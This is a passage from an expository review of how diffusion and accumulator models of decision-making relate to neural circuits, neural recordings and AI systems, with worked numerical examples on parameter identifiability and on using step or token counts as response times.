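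When the λ fitted in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model was positive, its correlation with the circuit's self-excitation was 0.89. When λ was negative, the correlation was only 0.29, and even that was probably due to one unusual data set. The fitted λ may therefore be a usable measure of self-excitation when it is positive, but it gives little information about how weak the self-excitation is when it is negative.

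Mutual inhibition had no visible effect on any fitted parameter. Even fitting the Ising model recovered inhibition only when nothing else varied, and failed when self-excitation varied too. This is probably for the same reason that leak and inhibition are hard to separate in the leaky competing accumulator. In a linear circuit, λ depends only on the sum of self-excitation and inhibition, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

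Wang and Donkin recommend the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model as an alternative to the diffusion model for measurement, since it is nearly as easy to fit. Self-excitation shortens the right tail of the response-time distribution, so it can in principle be distinguished from a lower threshold. With a few hundred trials, the difference may be too small to use, so a parameter recovery study should come first.

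### Fitting the self-excitation directly

Lam and colleagues used the same extra term on Wang's network. Besides the circuit with too much excitation, they made one with too little, by weakening the NMDA receptors on excitatory neurons by 2%. Both changes lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The circuit with too much excitation was impulsive and decided too early. The one with too little sometimes reached no decision within the 2-second stimulus and then chose at random.

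They fitted an ordinary diffusion model to the unaltered circuit, kept its drift rate and noise, and estimated only λ for the altered circuits. The estimates were 6.75 per second for the impulsive circuit and −7.77 for the indecisive one. Since only λ could change, the effects of both alterations could appear only in λ, so this fit does not show that λ describes them better than a threshold would. In a further fit to all three circuits together, with drift rate and noise shared, λ was 6.33 for the impulsive circuit, −4.61 for the indecisive one and 1.18 for the unaltered one.

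The fit also used the number of trials without a decision, which Lam and colleagues counted from the simulated firing rates. No behavioural experiment provides this number, because a participant who guesses presses a key just like one who has decided.

They then ran recovery simulations to check whether choices alone could yield λ if the experimenter added a brief pulse of motion at different moments. Drift rate and noise were also free to vary. With the boundaries fixed, changing both is equivalent to moving the threshold, so the test was fair. The estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 0.41 with 20 possible pulse times and 220,000 trials in total, and 1.51 with three pulse times and 33,000 trials. If the error scales with the inverse square root of the number of trials, 3,300 trials would give a standard deviation of nearly 5, almost as large as the effects. The design therefore suits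 well-trained animals or pooled data better than a single human volunteer.

Pulses could also help to locate a deficit. In a fourth version of the circuit, Lam and colleagues halved the difference in input between the two groups, as if an earlier visual area had become less selective. Accuracy fell much as it had in the other altered circuits. Every pulse had less influence, but the relative influence of early and late pulses stayed nearly the same. In the impulsive circuit, by contrast, early pulses gained influence and late ones lost it.

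### Reducing a circuit to one equation

In *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, Roxin and Ledberg (2008) explain mathematically why a network of 2,000 neurons behaves enough like a single running total for any of these fits to work. Their argument applies to circuits in which two groups of neurons compete until one wins, and it is most accurate when the input is near the critical level at which the resting state becomes unstable.

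Near that level, only one pattern of activity changes slowly, in which one group rises while the other falls. Every other pattern dies out fast. For example, if a disturbance to the total activity decays at a rate of 20 per second, only 5% of it remains after 0.15 s, while the difference between the groups may take a second to develop. After a brief initial period, therefore, only the difference X needs tracking.

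The symmetry of the circuit restricts the equation for X further. When both groups receive the same input, swapping their labels turns X into −X and must leave the behaviour unchanged. An X² term would break this rule, because it would push towards the same answer whichever group was ahead. An X³ term is allowed. In the notation used here, the simplest equation that fits is

dX = (v + λX + γX³) dt + s dW

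The drift v is proportional to the difference between the two inputs. The coefficient λ depends on the input common to both groups, and is negative below the critical level and positive above it. The sign of γ depends on the recurrent excitation, and is positive when this is strong. Everything else about the circuit, including the number of neurons, the types of receptor and the strength of the inhibition, can affect X only through the four coefficients. Roxin and Ledberg derived the same equation from three circuit models, one of them a network of spiking neurons. Two circuits with different wiring but the same coefficients produce the same choices and decision times, given equivalent thresholds, so no behavioural model could tell them apart.

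In the equation, raising the common input raises λ, which makes decisions faster and less accurate. This is another possible explanation of why people make more errors when they hurry. Roxin and Ledberg fitted data from two people who were told to respond within 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. They reproduced each person's accuracy and mean correct response times by changing only the common input, not the threshold.

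In some circuits with strong recurrent excitation, moving the circuit's threshold would barely change response times, because X accelerates as it grows. If X were growing exponentially at a rate of 10 per second near the threshold, it would double every 0.07 s, so doubling the threshold would add only 0.07 s to a decision. In one simulated trial from Roxin and Ledberg, doubling the threshold lengthened the response time by less than 10%. A threshold close to resting activity has much more influence, because X is still changing slowly there. The fitted threshold can therefore stay nearly the same when the circuit's threshold doubles, and it can also change when nothing has happened to the circuit's threshold.

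The cubic term can also make errors slower or faster than correct responses, depending on the common input, even if nothing varies between trials. The full diffusion model needs variability in drift rate or starting point to produce these differences. Fitting that model to such a circuit would probably give non-zero estimates of variability that the circuit does not have.

### A simulated basal ganglia

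The two-group networks represent a small patch of cortex. Choosing an action also involves the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help release some actions and hold back others. Dunovan and colleagues mention earlier simulations by Ratcliff and Frank, in which the fitted threshold varied with activity in one of these structures, the subthalamic nucleus. The study by Dunovan and colleagues used a more detailed network of spiking neurons.

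This network has a separate channel for each of two actions. Within each channel, direct-pathway neurons promote the action and indirect-pathway neurons suppress it. The network responds when activity in the thalamus, which receives the output of the basal ganglia, reaches 30 spikes per second in either channel.

Dunovan and colleagues first used a smaller simulation to work out how learning would change the synapses if the left action earned a reward on 65%, 75% or 85% of trials and the right action on the rest. They applied the results to the full network by changing only the connections from the cortex to the direct pathway, then ran 2,500 trials for each reward level. As the reward level for the left action rose, the network chose left on 64%, 85% and virtually 100% of trials, and its mean response time for left choices fell slightly, from 477 to 467 and 460 milliseconds.

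In the fitted diffusion model, drift rate varied with the difference in direct-pathway activity between the two channels, and the threshold varied with the overall activity of the indirect pathway. The fitted threshold varied even though the level of thalamic activity that triggered a response stayed at 30 spikes per second. The connections from the cortex to the indirect pathway did not change either. The indirect pathway's activity changed because stronger direct pathways altered the feedback from the thalamus. A change at one set of synapses can therefore affect the fitted drift rate and the fitted threshold by separate routes, and a researcher who saw both parameters change might wrongly infer two causes.

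The fits used the simulated activity on each trial to predict the diffusion parameters, so they had more information than behaviour alone provides. This probably helped, because the network made almost no errors at the highest reward level, and drift rate is hard to separate from threshold in data without errors. *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans* addresses the same question in people and describes earlier work in which switching the rewards between two actions lowered people's drift rates and sometimes also raised their thresholds.

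### Other circuits, other mappings

Every result of this kind depends on the circuit that generated the data. Background input changed only the fitted threshold in Wang's network, but it would change both threshold and drift rate in a much simpler circuit. In this circuit, two neurons fire at random, at 60 and 40 spikes per second, and the response depends on which is first to lead by a fixed number of spikes. The difference in counts grows by 20 per second on average, with a variance of 60 + 40 = 100 per second, so the noise s is 10. Background input that adds 22 spikes per second to both neurons leaves the average growth at 20 but raises the noise to √144 = 12. A diffusion fit with s fixed at 10 would then underestimate both drift rate and threshold by 17%, which would look like poorer evidence and lower caution.

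Mathematical results can sometimes replace the simulations. *Spiking neural models for decision-making tasks with learning* compares the diffusion model with a model that counts random spikes, and proves a limit on how far their decision times can differ. It also presents a network of interacting neurons that learns the categories from experience and is provably close to the diffusion model, but this guarantee does not extend to brains with a different circuit. There are other candidate circuits, such as the spiking network in Duggins and Eliasmith's (2024) *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, which addresses what happens when people hurry.

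Changing one parameter at a time is also artificial, because a drug that blocks NMDA receptors may act on excitatory and inhibitory neurons together. When Lam and colleagues weakened both slightly and in proportion, the network's accuracy stayed about the same. A drug could therefore alter synapses throughout the circuit with almost no visible effect on choices. The simulated firing rates might still differ. *Relating Accumulator Model Parameters and Neural Dynamics* (Purcell and Palmeri, 2016) examines how such activity relates to the parameters of accumulator models.

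The same network architecture can reach decisions in different ways. Martí, Deco and colleagues (2008), in *A Fluctuation-Driven Mechanism for Slow Decision Processes in Reverberant Networks*, studied competing networks whose resting state stays stable while the stimulus is on. Activity stays near its resting level until a large enough chance fluctuation tips the network into one of the two choices. A stronger stimulus can make a jump to the correct choice more likely, so accuracy and response times still change with difficulty. Fitting the diffusion model to such a network would give a drift rate, even though little evidence builds up before the jump.

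## Using neural activity to separate mechanisms

Neural recordings could distinguish a diffusion process from a circuit that stays near rest until a random fluctuation triggers a choice, even if the diffusion model fits the circuit's behaviour well. Activity should build up throughout the decision in a diffusion process, but rise only at the end in such a circuit. Many other pairs of mechanisms are harder to tell apart because the same feature of the recorded activity can have several causes.

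### Reading parameters from activity

Without noise, an accumulator's parameters could be read directly from its activity. Accumulation would begin when activity starts to rise, the rate of growth would give the drift rate, the baseline would give the starting point, and the final level would give the threshold. Purcell and Palmeri examined how well these relationships hold with noise by varying the parameters of simulated accumulators and measuring the resulting activity. In some cases the activity directly showed which mechanism had changed, even when the models predicted identical behaviour. In other cases, different mechanisms produced surprisingly similar activity.

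The hurried participant's behaviour could not show whether the circuit's stopping point fell or its resting activity rose, but neurons' baseline and final firing rates can help distinguish the two. If the neurons normally fire at 20 spikes per second when a trial begins and at 60 when the response occurs, a recording would show whether hurrying lowered the final rate to 50 or raised the baseline to 30.

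Growth rate is less reliable. The first participant, with a drift rate of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.14, starts 0.07 away from each boundary. Evidence for the correct answer must therefore grow at an average of 0.35 per second on a trial with a decision time of 0.2 s, and 0.10 per second on a trial with a decision time of 0.7 s. The drift rate was the same on both trials, but noise made the first one faster. A researcher who sorted the trials by response time would find steeper growth on the faster ones and could wrongly conclude that the drift rate varied between trials.

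Even a perfect recording of the evidence total would not help here. If a path ends a distance x from its starting point after t seconds, its probability under a drift rate v₁, relative to its probability under v₂, is

exp[ (v₁ − v₂)x/s² − (v₁² − v₂²)t/2s² ]

This formula depends on the path only through its end point and duration. With fixed boundaries and known noise, the full path therefore adds no information about drift rate beyond the choice and the decision time. It does provide information about other parameters. For example, larger changes from one instant to the next indicate more noise.

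Noise also affects the apparent onset. On a slow trial, the evidence may hover near its starting level before it rises, so accumulation seems to have begun late even if it began at the usual time. This matters because some explanations of hurrying depend on the onset. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* describes a model of monkeys' visual search in which an inhibitory gate blocks evidence below a minimum rate. In simulations, adjusting either the gate or the threshold reproduced the speed-accuracy trade-off. Adjusting the threshold changed activity at the moment of commitment but not the baseline or the onset. A stricter gate should delay the onset, since the incoming signal takes longer to exceed the minimum.

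### Ramps and steps

Researchers usually average recordings over many trials, which can hide what happens on each one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at a random moment, equally likely to be anywhere in the first half second. The average over trials would rise in a straight line from 20 to 40, just as it would if the rate climbed gradually on every trial. But the slope would depend on the spread of the jump times, and the neuron would not carry a running total.

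Latimer and colleagues looked for such jumps in single trials recorded from the lateral intraparietal area while monkeys judged moving dots. Averaged firing in this area looks like drift towards a threshold. A Bayesian comparison favoured stepping over diffusion in about three quarters of the neurons. Critics disputed both the comparison and the suitability of the data. They objected, among other things, that the fitted diffusion model allowed impossible negative firing rates.

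The two accounts are hard to separate because spikes are random. Halfway through the rise in the example, a 50-millisecond window contains an average of 1.5 spikes under either account. If the neuron steps, the expected count is 1 on half the trials and 2 on the other half, which raises the variance of the count from 1.50 to 1.75. With this window alone, it would take nearly 400 trials for that difference to reach two standard errors. A noisy ramp also varies between trials, so the variance of its spike count would be even closer to the step's.

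Researchers can use simulated spikes to test whether a method works despite this randomness. Purcell and Palmeri simulated spikes as a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random around an underlying rate that the researcher knows. A researcher can run a model-recovery study by generating spikes from both ramps and steps, then checking whether the comparison correctly identifies which produced them.

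Good recovery would show only that the comparison works for the kinds of ramp in the simulation. When an accumulator amplifies its own activity at 10 per second, most of the rise takes place within about 0.2 s. If the simulated ramps are all straight, good recovery does not show that the comparison would classify this accumulator correctly.

### Joint models

Purcell and Palmeri recommend modelling behaviour and neural activity together instead of interpreting the neural activity on its own. In a joint model, at least one parameter or internal quantity must account for both kinds of data. In the simplest version, the fit maximises the sum of two log likelihoods, one for choices and response times and one for neural measurements.

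Suppose behaviour alone gives a non-decision time of 0.30 s with a standard error of 0.04 s, and a neural measurement gives 0.34 s with a standard error of 0.02 s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the joint estimate is the average of the two values, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error. The result is 0.332 s with a standard error of 0.018 s, which is more precise than either estimate.

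If the true value is 0.30 s and the neural method consistently overestimates it by 0.04 s, four fifths of that error enters the joint estimate. The standard error still shrinks to 0.018 s, because it doesn't measure bias. The joint estimate depends more on the neural measurement when the behavioural data constrain the parameter less.

### When neural data can separate equivalent models

Neural data do not automatically resolve an ambiguity in behaviour. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives a formal condition for reinforcement-learning models that predict the same choices. The core of the argument applies equally to choices and response times. If B is the behaviour and N the neural data, then

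P(B, N) = P(B) × P(N | B)

If two models make identical behavioural predictions, P(B) is the same for both. Neural data can then separate them only if P(N | B) differs, meaning that the models predict different neural activity for the same behaviour.

Zhu's result also requires assumptions about how the internal quantity produces the measurement. For example, the measurement noise must be the same under both models, and the researcher must fix in advance which functions could relate the internal quantity to the neural signal. The condition applies to unlimited data, so even when it holds, the difference between the models may still be too small to detect in a real experiment.

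The choice of functions matters when comparing a collapsing threshold with an urgency signal that multiplies the accumulated evidence. If a neuron's firing rate always rises with the quantity that triggers the response, later responses should occur at lower firing rates than earlier ones under a collapsing threshold, but at the same rate under urgency.

Testing this prediction requires only the order of the firing rates. Showing that the threshold had halved would require a stronger assumption, such as a straight-line relation between firing and the internal quantity, because Zhu shows that differences in size can't be recovered without one. If the relation may change during the trial, the test fails. A neuron could fire at a constant level at the response because it encodes unamplified evidence with a gain that grows over time while the threshold falls.

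### Estimating the noise

Behavioural data alone don't determine the unit of evidence in the diffusion model, so researchers usually set the noise to a constant. In *Cognitive models of decision-making with identifiable parameters*, Nunez, Schubert and colleagues (2025) instead tied the threshold to an external observation, such as a neural signal, and showed that the noise, drift rate and threshold could then be estimated together.

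In the example of the participant whose noise rose after a bad night's sleep, behaviour gives v/s = 1.0 and a/s = 1.4 before the bad night, and v/s = 0.8 and a/s = 1.12 after it. If a neural signal indicates that the threshold was 0.14 both times, the noise must have risen from 0.10 to 0.125 and the drift rate stayed at 0.10.

The signal now supplies the missing unit, which must stay the same from night to night. Suppose poor sleep also weakens the signal by 20% without changing the threshold. The researcher would measure the threshold as 0.112, calculate a noise of 0.10 and a drift rate of 0.08, and reach the same wrong conclusion as when the noise was fixed by convention. Estimating the signal's scale separately for each night would not help, because the researcher can't use behaviour to distinguish a change in scale from a change in noise.

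### Collapsing thresholds and non-decision time

Researchers have also used neural timing to estimate collapsing thresholds, whose parameters are hard to recover even with more accurate calculations of the likelihood. Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model*, attribute this difficulty to a trade-off between the threshold parameters and non-decision time.

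Take boundaries at ±A/(1 + bt), where t is the decision time, A the starting height and b the decay rate. The experimenter observes the response time r, which is t + t0. As a function of r, the upper boundary is

A / (1 + b(r − t0)) = 1 / (P + Qr)

where P = (1 − bt0)/A and Q = b/A. The boundary therefore depends on only two combinations of the three parameters. Rasanan and colleagues conclude that A, b and t0 cannot be estimated simultaneously from behaviour.

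For example, changing A from 0.07 to 0.078, b from 2 to 2.22 and t0 from 0.30 s to 0.25 s leaves the boundary unchanged at every response time, apart from rounding. At 0.8 s after the stimulus, it is 0.035 in both cases.

But the two sets of values predict different data, because t0 also determines when accumulation starts. With t0 = 0.25 s, the evidence has an extra 0.05 s to reach the boundary. If drift rate and noise are both 0.10, about 9% of responses (about 45 in 500 trials) occur within 0.35 s of the stimulus, compared with 1% (about 5 in 500) when t0 is 0.30 s.

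With unlimited data, the ambiguity disappears if t0 is the same on every trial. No response can occur before t0, but some occur almost immediately after it, so t0 is the lower limit of the response times. Subtracting it gives the decision times, and the proof by Fudenberg and colleagues shows that these determine the threshold at each moment, as long as the drift rate is not zero. A reviewer of the preprint raised a related objection, that non-decision time only shifts the whole distribution earlier or later, while a collapse changes its shape.

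The threshold is therefore hard to identify in practice, though not impossible in principle. Few responses occur close to the non-decision time, t0, and the starting height of the boundary mainly affects those few. If non-decision time varies between trials, the earliest responses can be used to estimate only its minimum, and identifying the threshold requires further assumptions about how it varies.

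The algebra helps explain which estimates fail. For an exponential threshold, A exp(−bt), the boundary as a function of response time depends on b and on the product A exp(bt0). The decay rate b therefore appears separately, while A and t0 can offset each other. For a hyperbolic threshold, every parameter is mixed with another. In simulations by Rasanan and colleagues, fitting behaviour alone gave unusable estimates of the starting threshold for both shapes, but poor estimates of the decay rate only for the hyperbolic one.

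### What noisy timing adds

Rasanan and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 trials. For each trial, they generated a choice, a response time and a noisy measurement of non-decision time. They assumed that the average of these measurements equals the model's t0, then fitted the measurements together with the choices and response times.

Recovery improved greatly, and with 500 trials the estimated thresholds closely followed the true ones. For the exponential shape, 100 trials were enough to estimate both threshold parameters accurately. The hyperbolic decay rate remained the hardest parameter to estimate and needed more than 250 trials.

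Even measurements with a standard deviation of 0.9 s gave better parameter recovery than behaviour alone. That is longer than most of the decisions in the two experiments they later analysed, but the fit uses the measurements mainly to estimate one average, which has a standard error of only 0.04 s over 500 trials. Averaging does not remove a constant bias. When Rasanan and colleagues made the measurements up to 60 ms too long, the fits underestimated the starting threshold and decay rate, and when the measurements were too short, the fits overestimated them. The estimates still correlated highly with the true values, so they may be safer for ranking people than for measuring any one person's threshold.

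A second fitting method, based on neural networks, recovered the threshold parameters from behaviour alone significantly better than the first method, especially for the hyperbolic shape. This suggests that the behavioural data contain some information about all three parameters. However, the networks were trained on parameter values from the same distribution that generated the test data, and this prior information may account for part of the improvement.

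Rasanan and colleagues also tested whether the timing measurements prevent a false finding of collapse. They simulated people with fixed thresholds and variable drift rates, which produce slow errors as collapsing thresholds do, then fitted a model with collapsing thresholds and a constant drift rate. The estimated decay rate was close to zero in more than 75% of data sets and exceeded 0.1 in only 5%. A reviewer pointed out that many of the simulated people may have had few slow errors. If only 10% of the data sets had clear slow errors, a false collapse in 5% of all data sets would amount to half of those with clear slow errors.

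### Two EEG data sets

For real data, Rasanan and colleagues timed the decision using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. An algorithm called the hidden multivariate pattern method locates a sequence of brief events in each trial's recording. They treated the interval between two of these events as the decision and subtracted it from the response time to get the non-decision time.

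The first data set came from 26 people who judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. Each completed eight blocks of 140 trials, half with instructions to be fast and half to be accurate. The algorithm found five events. The researchers interpreted the third as attention turning to the stimulus, and the decision ran from that event to the last. In the second data set, 25 people judged moving dots after a cue that stressed either speed or accuracy. The algorithm found four events when the cue stressed accuracy but only three when it stressed speed, and the second-to-last stage served as the decision.

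| | Contrast task | Moving-dot task |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting shape, with EEG timing | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| Starting threshold when hurried | Lower | Lower |
| Decay rate when hurried | Higher | Lower |

In both experiments, most people's estimated thresholds fell during the trial, and the collapsing-threshold models had better Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores than a fixed threshold with variable drift rates. In the contrast task, an exponential model fitted to behaviour alone suggested that the instructions did not affect the starting threshold, but adding EEG timing to the same model gave a lower starting threshold when people hurried.

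The simulations give some reason to prefer the fit with EEG timing, but the comparison of fits is less convincing. Rasanan and colleagues report that EEG timing improved the BIC even when it was calculated on choices and response times alone. This should not happen if the models are otherwise the same. When a model is fitted to behaviour alone, its non-decision time can take any value, including the one the EEG indicates, so its best fit to behaviour must be at least as good. Either the fitting procedure did not find the best fit or the models differed in some other way. One reviewer suspected that only the model with EEG timing allowed non-decision time to vary.

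Reviewers also asked for a model-recovery study, because a model with a collapsing threshold can be selected in a comparison even when its estimated collapse is close to zero. In the contrast task, the fixed-threshold model appeared to match overall accuracy better than the collapsing-threshold model that had the best BIC. In the moving-dot task, errors were faster than correct responses when people hurried, and none of the models reproduced this pattern. The results add to the evidence that thresholds collapse in these two tasks, but they don't settle the wider dispute about collapsing thresholds.

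### Three brain regions in rats

A joint model can also describe the activity of individual neurons. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024) analysed data from a task in which rats heard random clicks from the left and right, then turned towards the side that had produced more. The data included about 37,000 choices from 11 rats and recordings from 141 neurons whose firing differed between left and right choices.

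In the model, each click changes an evidence total X. X also changes at a rate λX, as in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, so late clicks count for more when λ is negative and early clicks count for more when it is positive. Accumulation stops if X reaches a bound, but the rat responds only after the clicks end. Each neuron's firing rate depends on the same X through its own slope and baseline, and the sign of X at the end usually determines the choice. DePasquale and colleagues used simulated spikes and choices to check that the fit could recover the parameters.

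The model was fitted separately to data from each of three brain regions. Leaky accumulation best described both the posterior parietal cortex and the anterior-dorsal striatum. The frontal orienting fields had a positive λ and a low bound, so early clicks dominated and later ones often had no effect. None of these accumulators matched the one that best described the rats' choices when the model was fitted to choices alone.

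The recordings from each region came from different rats, so differences in the animals' strategies could have explained the contrast. But λ did not differ significantly between the groups in fits to choices alone. Most of the parietal neurons came from one rat and most of the striatal neurons from another, so the values for those regions may not be typical.

DePasquale and colleagues suggest that regions with opposite biases could combine to produce balanced behaviour. Suppose λ is 2 per second in an unstable region and −2 in a leaky one. A click heard half a second before the end of the trial then has 2.7 times the weight of a final click in the unstable region and 0.37 times in the leaky one. Averaging the two gives 1.5, which is closer to equal weighting than either region alone. A researcher who fitted only behaviour could find nearly perfect accumulation even though neither region accumulated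 perfectly.

The main source of noise also differed between the fits. In fits to choices, almost all of the noise came from the clicks rather than from the accumulation between them. In fits that included neural activity, the accumulation was very noisy, and there were large differences between trials before the first click. DePasquale and colleagues propose that accumulation noise in single regions averages out across the brain. If so, a noise level measured in one region would be the wrong value to use in a model of the animal's choices.

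In the striatum, a model in which each neuron followed its own accumulator, with independent noise, predicted new data better than a model with a single accumulator shared by the whole region. In the frontal orienting fields, the shared accumulator predicted new data slightly better.

The recordings did contain information about the rats' decisions, since including neural activity improved predictions of choice for all three regions. The joint model also predicted choices better than a regression that used the click difference and each neuron's spike count. But the result doesn't settle whether activity in the frontal orienting fields steps or ramps. An earlier analysis had described it as a step-like signal of the current choice. An unstable accumulator that soon hits a low bound produces much the same activity, and DePasquale and colleagues say that separating the two will take further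 experiments.

### What the neural signal measures

Every joint model assumes that the neural signal measures the parameter or quantity the model links it to. The model in the rat study assumed that a neuron's firing follows the accumulated evidence. The model of the EEG data assumed that two events marked the beginning and end of the decision. If the first event regularly came 40 milliseconds before accumulation began, the estimated non-decision time would be 40 milliseconds too short, and the fit would overestimate the starting threshold and the decay.

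A signal that measures only part of a process can bring back the original ambiguity. The N200, an EEG response that seems to reflect perceptual processing, captures at most part of non-decision time (t0), so researchers have linked it to t0 through a regression with free coefficients. Rasanan and colleagues explain that those coefficients then trade off with the collapsing threshold, much as t0 did before. Muscle recordings time the movement accurately but don't measure perception, and some of the muscle activity appears to reflect evidence accumulation.

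Linking a parameter to the neural signal it most obviously resembles can sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion. Heitz and Schall studied monkeys under instructions that favoured speed or accuracy. The monkeys' behaviour suggested a higher threshold when accuracy mattered, as standard models predict, but their neurons reached lower firing rates at the response, and the speed of the build-up changed greatly. A researcher who fitted a joint model with final firing rate as a direct measure of threshold would have concluded that the monkeys needed less evidence when they were being careful. Schall (2019) observes that accumulator models can validly explain neurons only if the models' parameters correspond to neural measures in the right way.

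A good fit cannot confirm the link between a neural signal and a parameter if the signal was used to set that parameter. *Balancing true and false detection of intermittent sensory targets* set its models' decision bounds from EEG activity in the beta frequency range, so the models were certain to reproduce that activity. It tested them against a different signal, the centro-parietal positivity, which builds up as people accumulate evidence. With a steady input, this signal should build up at a constant rate if there is no leak, whereas a leak of 2 per second should slow the build-up to 61% of its initial rate after a quarter of a second. The centro-parietal positivity could therefore show that a model was wrong even though beta activity had set its bounds.

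Interfering with a brain region tests whether its activity contributes to the choice or only accompanies it. DePasquale and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used drugs to silence rats' frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain. The rats' choices then depended more on recent clicks, as one would expect after silencing a region that favours early evidence.

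## Fitting response-time models to AI systems

A neural network's running time depends on its hardware, so researchers who compare networks with people usually count its processing steps instead. They can fit the diffusion model to step counts as easily as to seconds. But the fitted threshold describes something in the network only if the network stops when its accumulated evidence reaches a criterion, and many networks stop for other reasons.

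### What takes the place of response time

Ordinary image-recognition networks always give the same answer to the same image, and they do as much computation for an easy image as for a hard one. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) presents a network designed to decide more like people, with answers and response times that both vary. According to *Explaining Features of Simple Human Decisions Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), a dissertation on the same network, RTNet has noisy connection weights and processes an image repeatedly until the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. RTNet reproduces the right-skewed response times and the speed-accuracy trade-off seen in people. When 60 people judged images of digits, RTNet's accuracy, response times and confidence for individual images correlated with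 theirs.

RTNet does stop at a criterion that its designers built in, so a diffusion fit would have a real threshold to recover. It is a less exact model of any particular person. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* notes that people are less consistent than RTNet when they see the same stimulus several times. RTNet also requires so much computing that the researchers tuned its two main parameters to average human data instead of fitting each person.

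*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) also starts from images. Simulated neurons produce spikes, and a decoder updates the probability of each answer as the spikes arrive. The model reproduces Hick's law, the finding that response times grow with the logarithm of the number of alternatives.

Recurrent networks process an input over a series of steps, and researchers often add the stopping rule afterwards. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* counts a response from the moment when two outputs differ by more than 0.8 for three time points in a row. The network keeps running until the trial ends, 500 ms after the motion begins. If the outputs never meet this criterion, the researchers set the response time to 600 ms. Assigning a fixed time in this way can distort a fit. Suppose 90%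 of the response times average 300 ms with a standard deviation of 60 ms, and the other 10% are set to 600 ms. Including the 600 ms values roughly triples the variance and, at the same accuracy, lowers the EZ drift rate by 25%.

*Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* counts the steps a recurrent network needs, or the layers a network without recurrence needs, to reach a confidence level that the researchers choose. That choice can change which images look hard. Suppose a recurrent network's confidence after each of four steps is 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 for one image, and 0.65, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.92 for another. The first image takes two steps to reach 0.60 and the second takes one, but to reach 0.80 the first takes three and the second takes four. A threshold fitted to these counts would mostly reflect the level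 the researchers chose.

Some recurrent networks may give no useful step count. According to *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023), standard training makes a network reach its answer on the same final step for every input.

At each step of a navigation task, the network in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* either simulates a possible route or moves. The number of simulated routes serves as its thinking time, and a learned policy sets the probability of another simulation. If that probability stayed at 0.75, the network would simulate three routes on average before moving, without accumulating evidence or using a threshold.

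Reasoning language models write intermediate text before they answer, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text serves as their response time. The text ends when the model generates an end marker or reaches a token limit. A model might have learned to produce the marker once it is confident, but nothing in the procedure requires this. Each additional token also doesn't necessarily add evidence. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that each combination of model and task had its own best reasoning length, and suggests that longer reasoning may contain backtracking and wrong turns.

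### Seconds, steps and tokens

Suppose a network makes the same choices as the first participant and takes 100 steps for every second the participant takes. The variance of its step counts is then 10,000 times the variance of the participant's times in seconds. The EZ drift rate depends on the inverse fourth root of the variance, so with s fixed at 0.10 it falls to a tenth of the participant's. The threshold is s²L/v, so it rises tenfold.

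| | Participant, in seconds | Network, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate v | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Threshold a | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Non-decision time t0 | 0.30 | 30 |
| va/s² | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A researcher who compared the two columns might report that the network gathers evidence more slowly and is far more cautious, even though the two behave identically. The error comes from fixing the noise at 0.10 in both fits, because 0.10 over one second and 0.10 over one step define different units of evidence.

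The product va/s² does not depend on the unit of time, but in the EZ model it equals the log odds of a correct answer, so comparing it between a person and a network only compares their accuracy. Ratios within each system are more informative. For example, if harder stimuli halve the drift rate in both, that is a real similarity, provided that a step means the same thing in easy and hard trials.

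Token counts are also hard to compare across language models, which divide text into tokens differently, and the counts may be rounded. *Think Fast* (2026), which plots o3-mini's token counts against human solving times, notes that the counts come in multiples of 64. This rounding adds error with a standard deviation of about 18 tokens, which hardly matters if counts vary by hundreds but could nearly double the variance on a very easy problem.

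### A visual search with 320,000 locations

Stretching the time axis does not change whether a distribution is symmetrical or has a long tail relative to its width. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) therefore propose using the shapes of response-time distributions to infer mechanisms in systems whose internals are hard to inspect. They demonstrate the method with visual search and suggest that it could apply to large AI systems.

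Participants looked for an emoticon of 7 × 7 black and white pixels hidden among random black and white pixels. The image contained between 400 and nearly 320,000 pixels, each counted as one location. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues subtracted the time people took to find a bright pink target, to allow for mouse movements and display time.

They compared human times with three models:

- The random diffusion model takes a noisy sample at a random location, updates the probability that the target is at each location, and responds when one probability exceeds a threshold.
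- The guided diffusion model follows the same rule but always samples the location where the target currently seems most likely to be.
- The spiking network examines a field of 90 × 90 pixels at a random position, using filters that fire when a patch resembles the target. If a filter fires, the network looks again. If the same filter fires twice, the network checks the location against the true one, and moves on if it is wrong.

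The first two models gather evidence about thousands of locations, whereas the usual diffusion model gathers evidence about two answers. The spiking network stops based on both its own evidence and a final check that uses the correct answer. People can look closely at a possible target before responding, but they can't check it against the correct answer.

Van Valkenhoef and colleagues illustrated the response-time distributions with one participant's 1,398 trials. The participant's mean response time grew roughly linearly with the number of locations, as did those of all three models. The distributions differed more than the means. The participant had many fast responses and a long tail of slow ones, and the spiking network came closest to this pattern. The random diffusion model's minimum response time rose with image size, which the participant's data did not show.

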